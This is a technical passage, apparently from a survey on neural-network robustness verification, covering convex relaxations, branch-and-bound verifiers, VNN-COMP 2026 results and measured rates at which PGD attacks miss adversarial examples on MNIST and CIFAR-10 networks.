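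They also settled every test image for several networks that did have robust training, so the earlier certified accuracies for those networks can be compared with the true figures:

| Training of the MNIST network | ε | Earlier certified accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD examples | 0.1 | 84.59% | 90.26% | 5.67 |
| Against Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 1.44 |
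| Against Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 6.82 |
| Against Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 9.24 |
| Against Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 13.51 |

The last four rows show different networks of the same design, each trained for its own ε, so the shortfall does not grow purely because of ε. Still, at ε = 0.4 the certificate covered fewer than three quarters of the robust images, even though the network had been trained to do well on that bound.

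### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues show that a faster computer or a better solver can't close these gaps for a large family of verifiers. The family includes every method that relaxes each ReLU separately, such as intervals, Wong and Kolter's bound and CROWN. The best possible method in the family uses the full triangle at every unstable ReLU and the tightest ranges that the triangles allow. Salman and colleagues prove that working with the dual problem can't improve on that method's bound, even if the dual starts from the exact network rather than the relaxed one. In the one-input example, that bound is −0.07.

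Computing the limit for real networks took more than 22 CPU-years because each neuron needs its own linear programs. The networks below have two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and classify MNIST digits. Robust accuracy is given as a range where a complete verifier ran out of time on some images.

| Training | ε | Certified by Wong and Kolter's bound | Certified by the best triangle relaxation | Robust accuracy |
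|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33–79.57% |
| On PGD examples | 0.05 | 66.91% | 76.71% | 88.62–93.89% |
| On PGD examples | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63–83.75% |
| Against Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% |

For the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, using much more computation raised the certified accuracy by about 10 points but left it at least 27 points below the true robust accuracy. In a second experiment, on ten images from each dataset, the distance at which PGD found an error was 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance for MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training. Part of this gap may arise because PGD can overestimate the distance to the nearest error. The accuracy table doesn't have this problem, because the complete verifier proved the lower ends of its ranges.

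Verifiers can get past the barrier by using relaxations outside the family. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the relaxation of a single neuron beyond the triangle, and its fast version certifies more than the best triangle method could. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) instead describes a ReLU with input z and output a by the conditions a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0, which together force a = max(0, z). The last condition contains products of variables. The method collects all such products in one matrix and keeps only some of the properties that a true matrix of products must have. The result is a semidefinite program, which is slower to solve than a linear program but keeps some information about how neurons vary together.

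A verifier can also relax several ReLUs jointly. Treating the three ReLUs of the example as a group gives exactly 0.2, because the margin is a linear function of their outputs. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that this approach can still give inexact bounds on deeper networks. In the paper's example, the first layer can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1), which any convex relaxation of that layer must include. The rest of the network computes |a − 1| + |b − 1| from a pair (a, b). This is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every pair the first layer can output, so the bound is too low by at least 1. Other networks make the error arbitrarily large, even if the verifier uses the tightest convex relaxation of each layer. The proof shows that joint relaxations are incomplete, but because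 it uses networks built for the purpose, it does not show how loose the bounds are on ordinary ones.

### Proved limits of intervals

Interval analysis has stricter limits, and some of them hold however the network is built. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives a dataset of three points on a line, each surrounded by a region in which its label should hold. Whatever feed-forward ReLU network is used, interval analysis fails to certify at least one interval inside these regions.

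Their second theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer. It applies to points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels, where each point needs a certificate of robustness within a distance α of at most 1. If there are at least 2/α + 5 points (rounding 2/α up), interval analysis cannot certify robustness at every point for any such network. With α = 0.5, nine points are enough. Some one-hidden-layer network is robust at all nine, so the failure is entirely due to the verifier.

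Mirman and colleagues offer these theorems as part of the explanation for a gap on CIFAR-10, where the best certified accuracy was then about 60% and the best ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The theorems are weak evidence for so large a gap, because the three-point result requires certificates right up to the edge of each region, and the paper also cites an earlier positive result, a version of the universal approximation theorem for networks that can be analysed with intervals. Some of the gap may also come from images on which the trained networks really are vulnerable.

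### Training against a verifier's bound

Networks trained against a bound do much better on it in both tables above. Their training loss includes a term computed from the bound instead of the network's actual scores. With intervals, for example, this term uses the lowest score that the bound allows for the correct class and the highest scores that it allows for the others. Gradient descent can lower the term either by increasing the true margin or by shrinking the gap between the bound and the true margin.

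Slack can disappear without any change in what the network computes. Here is a second network for the earlier example:

m(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(−x) + 0.4·ReLU(x) + 0.6·(0.1 − ReLU(0.1 − ReLU(x)))

The second network gives the same margin as the first at every x. Interval analysis puts ReLU(x) in [0, 1], so the outer ReLU and the bracket both lie in [0, 0.1]. Every term after 0.2 is at least 0, so the lower bound is 0.2, which is exact. The second network therefore passes the interval test that the first fails, although they are equally robust. Intervals are exact here because the parts of m that depend on positive x combine into a function that never decreases. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every monotone piecewise-linear function of one variable has a network on which intervals are exact.

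Training can reduce slack partly by leaving fewer unstable ReLUs, since a stable ReLU adds no slack of its own. Tjeng and colleagues examined two MNIST networks of identical design, with 4,804 ReLUs each. At ε = 0.1, an average of 546 ReLUs were possibly unstable in the network trained on PGD examples, compared with 121 in the one trained against Wong and Kolter's bound. A linear relaxation of the second network therefore has far fewer ReLUs that can add slack. Networks trained against interval bounds also have little slack under those bounds. For one such MNIST network at ε = 0.3, interval bounds certified 91.79% of the images and a nearly exact solver certified 91.95%.

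This adaptation suits the network to one verifier, but not necessarily to others. Maleki and Adibi compared two MNIST networks of the same design at ε = 0.1, one trained against Wong and Kolter's linear bound and the other with a semidefinite method. The linear verifier certified 82% of the inputs for the first network and 42% for the second. A semidefinite verifier not used to train either network certified 88% for both, and PGD broke 12% of the inputs for the first and 10% for the second. The robust accuracies on these inputs therefore differ by at most 2 points, and the 40-point gap came from the linear verifier.

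*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) reports an even larger discrepancy. Its adversarially trained network had 77.4% accuracy under PGD, but verifiers based on linear programs could certify no more than 20.9%. A tighter semidefinite method certified 76.2%, so PGD overstated robust accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, and nearly all of the discrepancy came from the linear verifiers' loose bounds.

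A low certified accuracy is therefore evidence that a network is fragile only if something else shows that the verifier is tight on that network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) expresses certified robustness as a function of the network, ε and the certification method. Because certified accuracy depends on the verifier, ranking networks by it can also mislead, particularly when one of them was trained against the verifier used for the ranking.

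### Running verifiers in sequence

Maleki and Adibi measured how much time an evaluator saves by running a fast verifier first and a slower, tighter one only on the inputs still undecided. If the first verifier takes time T₁ per input and certifies a share p, and the second takes T₂, the average cost per input is

T₁ + (1 − p)T₂

The linear verifier takes negligible time compared with the semidefinite one, so the fraction of time saved is close to p, the fraction of inputs the linear verifier certifies. In the measurements, the cascade cut the average time by 82% on the network where the linear verifier certified 82% of the inputs, and by 42% on the network where it certified 42%. Certified accuracy stayed at 88% on both networks.

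A cascade always certifies at least as many inputs as its best member. It certified more in the MNIST test described earlier, but partly because the slower solver sometimes failed to converge, so the gain is weak evidence that the two relaxations have different strengths.

The same idea works inside one verifier. Dropping constraints from a relaxation loosens the bound but keeps it sound, so an evaluator can start with a few constraints and add more only when the proof fails. For one handwritten 8, a reduced semidefinite program ruled out eight of the nine wrong classes. Against the class "2", its lower bound on the margin was −0.036, too low to certify the digit. Using all the constraints raised the bound to 0.179, which certified the digit. Over the whole test, adding constraints in steps cut the running time by about 30% without losing any certificates.

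Maleki and Adibi tried only these two types of verifier, on small MNIST networks. On larger networks, the benefit depends on having a second verifier that is tighter but still practical to run. They suggest SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method that adds semidefinite constraints to fast bound propagation, for tighter bounds on deep networks. Their algorithm labels any input that no verifier can certify "non-robust", although its robustness is undecided.

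### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier from the network it starts with. The evaluator adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common class. If one class would win this vote by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that it also wins for every input within a certain distance. Certified accuracy from smoothing is therefore a lower bound on the robust accuracy of the smoothed classifier, not of the original network, and the two can disagree even on unperturbed images. Because a finite number of noisy copies gives only an estimate of the vote, the certificate holds "with high-probability", as Salman and colleagues put it, and has a stated chance of being wrong.

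## Settling the remaining inputs with a complete verifier

An attack and an incomplete verifier usually leave some images with neither an adversarial example nor a proof of robustness. A complete verifier can settle these images because it works with the network's exact behaviour, dividing the perturbation set S(x) into cases until it can resolve each one. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so an evaluator with limited computing time has to choose which images to verify and how long to spend on each.

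### Why the problem is hard

In any part of S(x) where no ReLU switches on or off, the network is linear, and a linear program quickly finds the smallest margin. A brute-force verifier would solve one such program for every on/off pattern. Tjeng and colleagues counted an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image for one small MNIST network, which allows up to 2¹²¹ patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁶.

Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete, as noted earlier, because ReLUs can encode logic puzzles. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, each variable is 0 or 1, and each clause is a condition such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. This clause fails only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and

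ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

is 1 for those values and 0 for the other seven combinations. Now build a margin by adding one such term for each clause and, for each variable, the term

ReLU(xᵢ) − 2·ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5)

which is 0 at xᵢ = 0 and xᵢ = 1 and positive in between. Let the original input have every xᵢ at 0.5, with ε = 0.5 under the ℓ∞ norm. The margin is positive there and never negative anywhere in the set. It reaches zero, which counts as an error, only where every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and no clause fails. Finding an adversarial example therefore means solving the puzzle, and a fast method for every network would be a fast method for 3-SAT, which computer scientists have sought without success for decades.

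*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks similarly built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables each. Even so, four of the competing verifiers solved the whole set.

### One ReLU as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, output a, and a new variable δ that records whether the ReLU is on. Tjeng and colleagues encode it as

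a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}

If δ = 0, the third condition and a ≥ 0 force a = 0, and a ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth conditions force a = z, and a ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. The two cases together give exactly a = max(0, z). Stable ReLUs need no δ. A solver can combine these conditions for every unstable ReLU with linear equations for the layers and limits on the pixels, and search for a point where some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. If no such point exists, the image is robust.

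Letting δ take any value from 0 to 1 turns the encoding back into the triangle relaxation. The network from the preceding section shows what this costs. Its margin is

m(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.6·ReLU(x − 0.1)

on [−1, 1], and the triangles gave a lower bound of −0.07 by allowing the third ReLU to output 0.45 at x = 0. There z = −0.1, l = −1.1 and u = 0.9, and δ = 0.5 makes both upper limits on a equal to 0.45. Once δ has to be 0 or 1, only δ = 0 is possible at that point and the output is 0.

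The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but loose ranges make it much slower to solve. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M on an MNIST network, where M is the larger of −l and u, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 77 minutes. Most of the extra time went into computing the ranges, because a loose range in one layer loosens the ranges in later layers.

### Branch and bound

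Mixed-integer solvers handle the δ variables by branch and bound, and so do most specialised verifiers. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers, which came from different research traditions, were special cases of the same loop:

1. Start a list of subproblems that contains only the whole perturbation set.
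2. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on its smallest margin. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, because it contains no errors.
3. Otherwise, search it for an error, for instance by running the network at the point where the relaxation has its minimum. If the network is wrong there, stop and return that point as an adversarial example.
4. If the search finds nothing, split the subproblem in two and add both parts to the list.
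5. Return to step 2. An empty list proves that the input is robust.

A verifier can split on a ReLU, requiring z ≤ 0 in one part and z ≥ 0 in the other. The ReLU is then linear in both parts and contributes no relaxation error. After enough splits, every ReLU is linear, so the linear program gives the exact minimum and the loop must end.

In the example, the bound for the whole set is −0.07, but the network's actual margin at x = 0 is 0.2, so step 3 finds no error. Splitting on the sign of x − 0.1 gives two parts:

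- For x ≤ 0.1, the third ReLU outputs 0. The margin is 0.2 + |x|, with a minimum of 0.2 at x = 0.
- For x ≥ 0.1, the third ReLU outputs x − 0.1. The margin is 0.26 + 0.4x, with a minimum of 0.30 at x = 0.1.

Both minima are positive, so one split certifies an input that no method in the single-ReLU family could certify.

Splitting on the sign of x also works, but only if the verifier recalculates the range of x − 0.1 in each part. With the old range, the third ReLU could still output 0.45 at x = 0, and the bound would stay at −0.07 in both parts. Bunel and colleagues found that recalculating ranges tightens the bounds but can be slow, and that updating only some layers is sometimes enough.

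The verifier can also split the input region itself. With plain interval bounds and repeated halving, the example needs four final pieces, [−1, 0], [0, 0.25], [0.25, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], with lower bounds of 0.20, 0.11, 0.21 and 0.16. The verifier computes seven interval bounds in total, compared with three linear programs when it splits on x − 0.1. Using more interval bounds in place of fewer linear programs can save time when the network has only a few inputs, but an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and halving the range of one pixel usually changes little. Bunel and colleagues therefore split image problems on ReLUs. To choose which ReLU to split, they quickly estimate how much each split would raise the lower bound.

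The same loop finds the error that PGD usually missed in the earlier one-dimensional example, where the margin was 1 + 0.5x − 8·ReLU(x − 0.8) on [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation limits the ReLU output to at most 0.1(x + 1), so the relaxed margin is 0.2 − 0.3x, which is lowest at x = 1. Running the network there gives a margin of −0.1, so x = 1 is an error. The verifier needs no splits to find it, because the relaxation bounds the margin over the whole interval instead of following the slope near the original input.

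### The order of work and the time limit

Branch and bound runs last, after the attack and the fast bounds, but it too may finish quickly. On one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues settled more than 95% of the images without branching and 99% with at most one node of the search tree, though the hardest image in the test set took 1,387 nodes.

Skipping the attack can make the upper bound worse. Tjeng and colleagues ran their encoding of that network through three solvers. The commercial solver Gurobi settled every image and gave an exact robust accuracy of 95.62%. GLPK, a free solver, ran out of time on almost 4% of the images and left an interval of 92.70% to 96.50%. PGD alone had lowered the upper bound to 95.89%, so the verifier with GLPK found fewer adversarial examples than PGD did.

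Images on which the complete verifier times out stay undecided and can leave a wide interval for the robust accuracy. With a limit of 1,200 seconds, Tjeng and colleagues could only place the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained MNIST network between 92.79% and 95.79%. For a network trained against a semidefinite bound, the interval ran from 69.19% to 85.64%. The earlier semidefinite verifier had certified 372 of the images on which the complete verifier timed out. Adding those certificates raises the lower end to 72.91%, so an incomplete verifier's proofs can still be useful after a complete one has run.

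Timeouts can also make a comparison between networks impossible. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, one a wider version of the other, with 1,000 seconds per image and all 10,000 test images:

| Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

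The last column assumes that the timeouts are the only undecided images. The wide network's certified accuracy is 5.8 points lower, but its robust accuracy could be higher. Raising the time limit would narrow the intervals but take more machine time. The 1,433 timeouts on the wide network alone used almost 17 days, if the verifier handled one image at a time.

### What makes an image slow to verify

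The number of unstable ReLUs predicts the running time much better than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues measured both on MNIST at ε = 0.1:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Possibly unstable, on average | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, against Wong and Kolter's bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
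| Large convolutional, against Wong and Kolter's bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |
| Two hidden layers, on PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer, against a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312.4 s |

The first two networks have the same design, yet one takes almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The network with 500 ReLUs takes nearly seven times as long as the one with 48,064, although they have similar numbers of unstable ReLUs. The bounds computed before branching also help to explain that difference. On the large network, they ruled out an average of 6.9 of the ten classes as possible predictions, which left the solver few to check, but they ruled out none on the network with 500 ReLUs.

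These comparisons use different networks, which may differ in other ways too. Ladner and colleagues describe a more direct test called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer stable ReLUs. The rewritten network is harder to verify although its robust accuracy is unchanged, so verification time is a poor guide to how robust a network is.

A larger ε also makes an image harder to verify, as Bunel and colleagues point out, because more ReLUs can then receive either positive or negative inputs. If verification takes too much compute at the ε of interest, an evaluator may still be able to settle the image at a smaller ε, and any adversarial examples found there remain valid at the larger one.

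A developer who controls the network can make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues set to zero the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer of the 500-ReLU network and the smallest 25% in the second, then rescaled the rest. The network's error on unperturbed images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23% of the images. The proven lower bound on robust accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%. The new bound applies to the sparse network, so the developer has to deploy that network to benefit from it.

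### Checking a random sample of survivors

An evaluator who can't verify every image can use a complete verifier to check how often the attack missed. The method is to draw a random sample from the attack's survivors and settle each image in it. If a share p of the survivors have adversarial examples that the attack didn't find, a sample of n survivors contains none of these misses with probability of about

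(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the survivors were misses, a random sample of 300 would have a 4.9% chance of containing none. So if the verifier certifies all 300, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the survivors are misses. This limit is roughly 3/n for a sample of n, so lowering it to 0.5% takes about 600 certified survivors, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Suppose an attack on 10,000 test images leaves 6,500 survivors, so the attack accuracy is 65.0%. If all 300 sampled survivors are robust, then with 95% confidence at most about 65 of the 6,500 are misses and robust accuracy is at least 64.35%. This bound is statistical, not certified, because most of the survivors have not been proved robust. It applies only to this attack and this network. The sample must also be random, which rules out using the 300 survivors that the solver finishes first, and allows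 using the first 300 in the file only if the file is in random order.

Running a fast incomplete verifier first can give a tighter bound from a sample of the same size. Suppose it certifies 5,600 of the 6,500 survivors, so any misses are among the other 900. If a complete verifier then certifies every image in a random sample of 300 from those 900, at most about 9 images are misses, and robust accuracy is at least 64.91%. This takes more work, because all 300 images need the complete verifier. In a random sample of 300 from all the survivors, only about 42 would need it, because the incomplete verifier would certify the rest.

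If the sample contains misses, the evaluator can estimate the miss rate instead of only setting an upper limit on it. Three misses in 300 suggest a rate of about 1%, with an upper limit of about 2.6% at the same confidence. The evaluator can also use those three inputs to improve the attack.

Timeouts are the main danger for this method. Suppose the verifier certifies 285 of the 300 images, finds no adversarial examples, and runs out of time on 15. Dropping the 15 and treating the rest as a random sample gives an upper limit of about 1.05%. That limit is valid only if the images that time out are no more likely to be misses than the others, but there is good reason to think they are more likely. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD's success rate drops sharply for images whose nearest adversarial example lies just inside ε. Such an image is also likely to be slow to verify. Its smallest margin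 is often only slightly below zero, so loose bounds can't settle it, and the region of errors that the solver has to find may be tiny.

The safe calculation counts every timeout as a possible miss. If 15 of 300 images time out, the upper limit is just under 8%, more than seven times the figure from dropping them. An evaluator can close most of this gap by giving those 15 images a longer time limit, a second verifier and a stronger attack, which takes far less compute than raising the time limit for the whole test set. Any images still undecided should stay in the sample as possible misses.

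### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition provides the best recent evidence of what complete verifiers can solve. Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the main track of the 2026 edition, using rented machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a set of problems also chooses its time limits, which in most cases may total at most six hours. Almost a third of the problems come from a single set in which small networks classify sentences rather than images.

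α,β-CROWN, a program that runs the Beta-CROWN method and its successors on graphics processors, came first and settled 3,164 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck was second with 3,108, or 92%. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. PyRAT settled 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

One entry, SuperSimple, does only the first two stages of the working order. It runs PGD, then tries two versions of CROWN, and leaves the problem undecided if neither gives a proof. It settled 1,551 problems, or 46%. The shares on four sets of image problems show where branch and bound made the difference:

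| Image problems | Network parameters | Average time limit | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 84.4% | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 80.0% | 79.0% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet, residual | 3.6 million | 100 s | 88.5% | 89.0% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | about 0.07 million | 100 s | 61.5% | 55.5% | none |

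On the first set, SuperSimple came within three points of the leaders, so an evaluator with similar networks would gain little from a more elaborate tool. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it found adversarial examples but proved no image robust. One reason is that the α,β-CROWN team, which supplied these two sets, had removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, while both leaders used one.

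Over the whole track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The more elaborate tool therefore mostly added proofs of robustness, and the attack had already found most of the errors.

The transformers are the smallest networks in the table and have the lowest shares, partly because their attention layers contain functions that are harder to verify than ReLUs. By contrast, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Some of those problems allow only one pixel to change, so solving them is weak evidence that the verifier can handle perturbations of the whole image.

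The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT's result is hard to check because the people who proposed the problems had removed the images on which PGD finds adversarial examples, so a known counterexample would be unlikely to contradict a false proof.

None of these shares is a robust accuracy, since the proposers chose the problems partly for their difficulty. The shares may also overstate how much the tools would settle in ordinary use, because the tools' developers supplied the settings and the CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN bounds, which makes them easier to verify than a typical classifier of the same size. Kaulen selected 60 problems from six certifiably trained networks to cover a range of running times, including 18 problems that had timed out after 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 63% of the 60, and SuperSimple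 settled 18%.

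## How often attacks miss: comparisons with exact results

Once a complete verifier has determined which images in a test set have adversarial examples, an evaluator can find the exact gap between attack accuracy and robust accuracy by counting the vulnerable images that the attack missed. Researchers have made such counts only for small networks, mostly with attacks that predate AutoAttack. In those tests, the share of vulnerable images that attacks missed ranged from under a tenth to more than four fifths.

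### Four networks with exact answers

The cleanest series of comparisons comes from Tjeng and colleagues. They ran PGD on four MNIST networks of the same design, then used their mixed-integer verifier to determine whether each of the 10,000 test images had an adversarial example for each network. The networks have two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a layer of 100 units, for a total of 4,804 ReLUs each. Training used Wong and Kolter's bound at the same ε as the test.

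| ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Overstatement of robust accuracy (points) | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 | 43% |

The miss rates in the last column exclude images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. At ε = 0.1, the network misclassifies 189 of the 10,000 original images. Another 249 images have adversarial examples, and PGD found one for 222 of these and missed 27, or 11%. Dividing 27 by all 438 errors would give 6%, but this would count the 189 images that needed no attack as successes for PGD.

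An evaluator who checks a random sample of survivors, as described in the previous section, estimates another rate, the share of the attack's survivors that are misses. For these networks it was 0.3%, 1.3%, 4.0% and 16%. A sample of 300 survivors would contain no misses 43% of the time for the first network, and about 48 misses for the fourth.

PGD missed a larger share at larger ε, but ε may not be the only reason, because each row is a different network and the network in the last row misclassifies a quarter of the clean images. Tjeng and colleagues also report exact results for a network with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs, trained on PGD examples. At ε = 0.1, PGD missed 71 of that network's 572 vulnerable images, or 12%, close to the rate for the convolutional network at the same ε.

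This PGD attack is weak by today's standard. Tjeng and colleagues gave it one random start per image when they analyzed which images it missed. AutoAttack searches in more varied ways and would probably find some of the errors that PGD missed. The table is good evidence that a respectable attack of its time could be 10 points off, but we can't infer much from it about how far off a current attack would be.

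### Misses just inside ε

The sharp drop in PGD's success rate just inside ε, mentioned earlier, was observed on the same four networks. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by minimum adversarial distortion, in bins 0.01 wide, and found that PGD succeeded on nearly all of those whose nearest adversarial example was close to the original image.

They attribute the drop to where the random start lands. When the nearest error is well inside the perturbation set, errors usually fill more of the set and more starting points lead to them. Errors may occupy only a small region at the edge if the nearest one is almost ε away.

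Even among images with the same minimum distortion, PGD did worse on the networks trained for a larger ε. Tjeng and colleagues also point out that someone could deliberately make a network look robust to PGD when it isn't, by training it so that as many images as possible have their nearest error just inside ε.

### Networks with a few unsettled images

If the verifier runs out of time on some images, any of them could be a miss, so the miss rate can only be given as a range. The range is narrow enough to be useful when there are few timeouts. Tjeng and colleagues report six networks with few timeouts. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, quote figures for four more from a study by Xiao and colleagues, who trained on PGD examples and added a penalty on unstable ReLUs to make verification faster. Those four are the rows marked "PGD examples,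 stable ReLUs" in the table below.

| Network and training | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 97.38% | 97.26–97.27% | 7–8% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% | 34% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD examples, stable ReLUs | 0.1 | 95.13% | 94.33–94.38% | 17–18% |
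| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD examples, stable ReLUs | 0.3 | 92.05% | 80.68–81.70% | 66–68% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, Wong and Kolter's bound | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, PGD examples, stable ReLUs | 2/255 | 49.92% | 45.93–47.79% | 16–26% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, PGD examples, stable ReLUs | 8/255 | 26.78% | 20.27–22.74% | 23–32% |
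| CIFAR-10, residual, Wong and Kolter's bound | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 18–23% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD examples | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% | 3–50% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 88.49% | 72.91–85.64% | 28–68% |

The last two rows give little information about how often PGD missed, because the verifier left too many images undecided. The other eight rows are nearly as informative as exact results. The residual network has 107,496 ReLUs, so miss rates around 20% are not limited to tiny networks, although this network classifies only 27% of unperturbed images correctly.

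PGD overstated the robust accuracy of the network in the fourth row by 10 to 11 points and missed two thirds of the vulnerable images. At the same ε, it missed 21% for the network of the same design trained against Wong and Kolter's bound. Training on PGD examples may have made the first network resistant to PGD in particular, but the two studies may also have run PGD with different settings. The figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

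Xiao and colleagues also verified a larger MNIST network at ε = 0.1 with no timeouts. Its exact robust accuracy was 95.6% and its accuracy under PGD was 96.58%. They ran the verifier on only the first 1,000 images, and PGD must have run on a different set, because 96.58% of 1,000 is not a whole number. The gap of about one point is therefore not an exact measure of PGD's overstatement. Sampling alone gives the 95.6% figure a standard error of about 0.65 points.

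### Binarized networks

Jia and Rinard obtained exact results on full test sets by using binarized networks, in which every hidden unit outputs 0 or 1 and, in their version, every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Verifying such a network is a pure logic problem, which their solver handled in well under a second per image. They compared the results with those of a 100-step PGD attack. Their small design resembles the small convolutional networks above, and their large one has four convolutional and three fully connected layers.

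| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Overstatement (points) | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 93.47% | 89.29% | 4.18 | 51% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 95.47% | 91.68% | 3.79 | 66% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 80.70% | 66.42% | 14.28 | 51% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 87.90% | 77.59% | 10.31 | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 33.70% | 26.13% | 7.57 | 37% |
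| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 38.22% | 30.49% | 7.73 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 24.60% | 18.93% | 5.67 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 26.41% | 22.55% | 3.86 | 31% |

These networks were trained for the ε in the table. Jia and Rinard also tested each one at other values, which shows the effect of ε on a single fixed network. The large MNIST network trained for ε = 0.1 gave these results:

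| Test ε | Accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.47% | 91.68% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 92.56% | 75.35% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 86.98% | 40.14% | 82% |

The last row is exact to within one image in 10,000, on which the solver timed out. PGD alone would have overstated robust accuracy in that row by almost 47 points.

Binarized networks are an unusually hard target for PGD. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attack has to use the gradient of a smoother stand-in function. On one small network, a better stand-in raised PGD's success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%. The choice of stand-in during training mattered even more. Jia and Rinard trained three versions of the large CIFAR-10 network for ε = 8/255 and attacked each with the stand-in used to train it:

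| Stand-in for the gradient | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off sharply outside a fixed range | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Smooth, fixed | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Smooth, tuned to strengthen the attack | 24.69% | 20.08% |

PGD puts the first version's robust accuracy at more than twice its true value. The second and third versions look equally robust under PGD, but their true robust accuracies differ by over 5 points. These results don't show that such high miss rates are typical of ordinary ReLU networks, but they are possible there too, since PGD missed two thirds of the vulnerable images on the ReLU network.

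### Errors in distance

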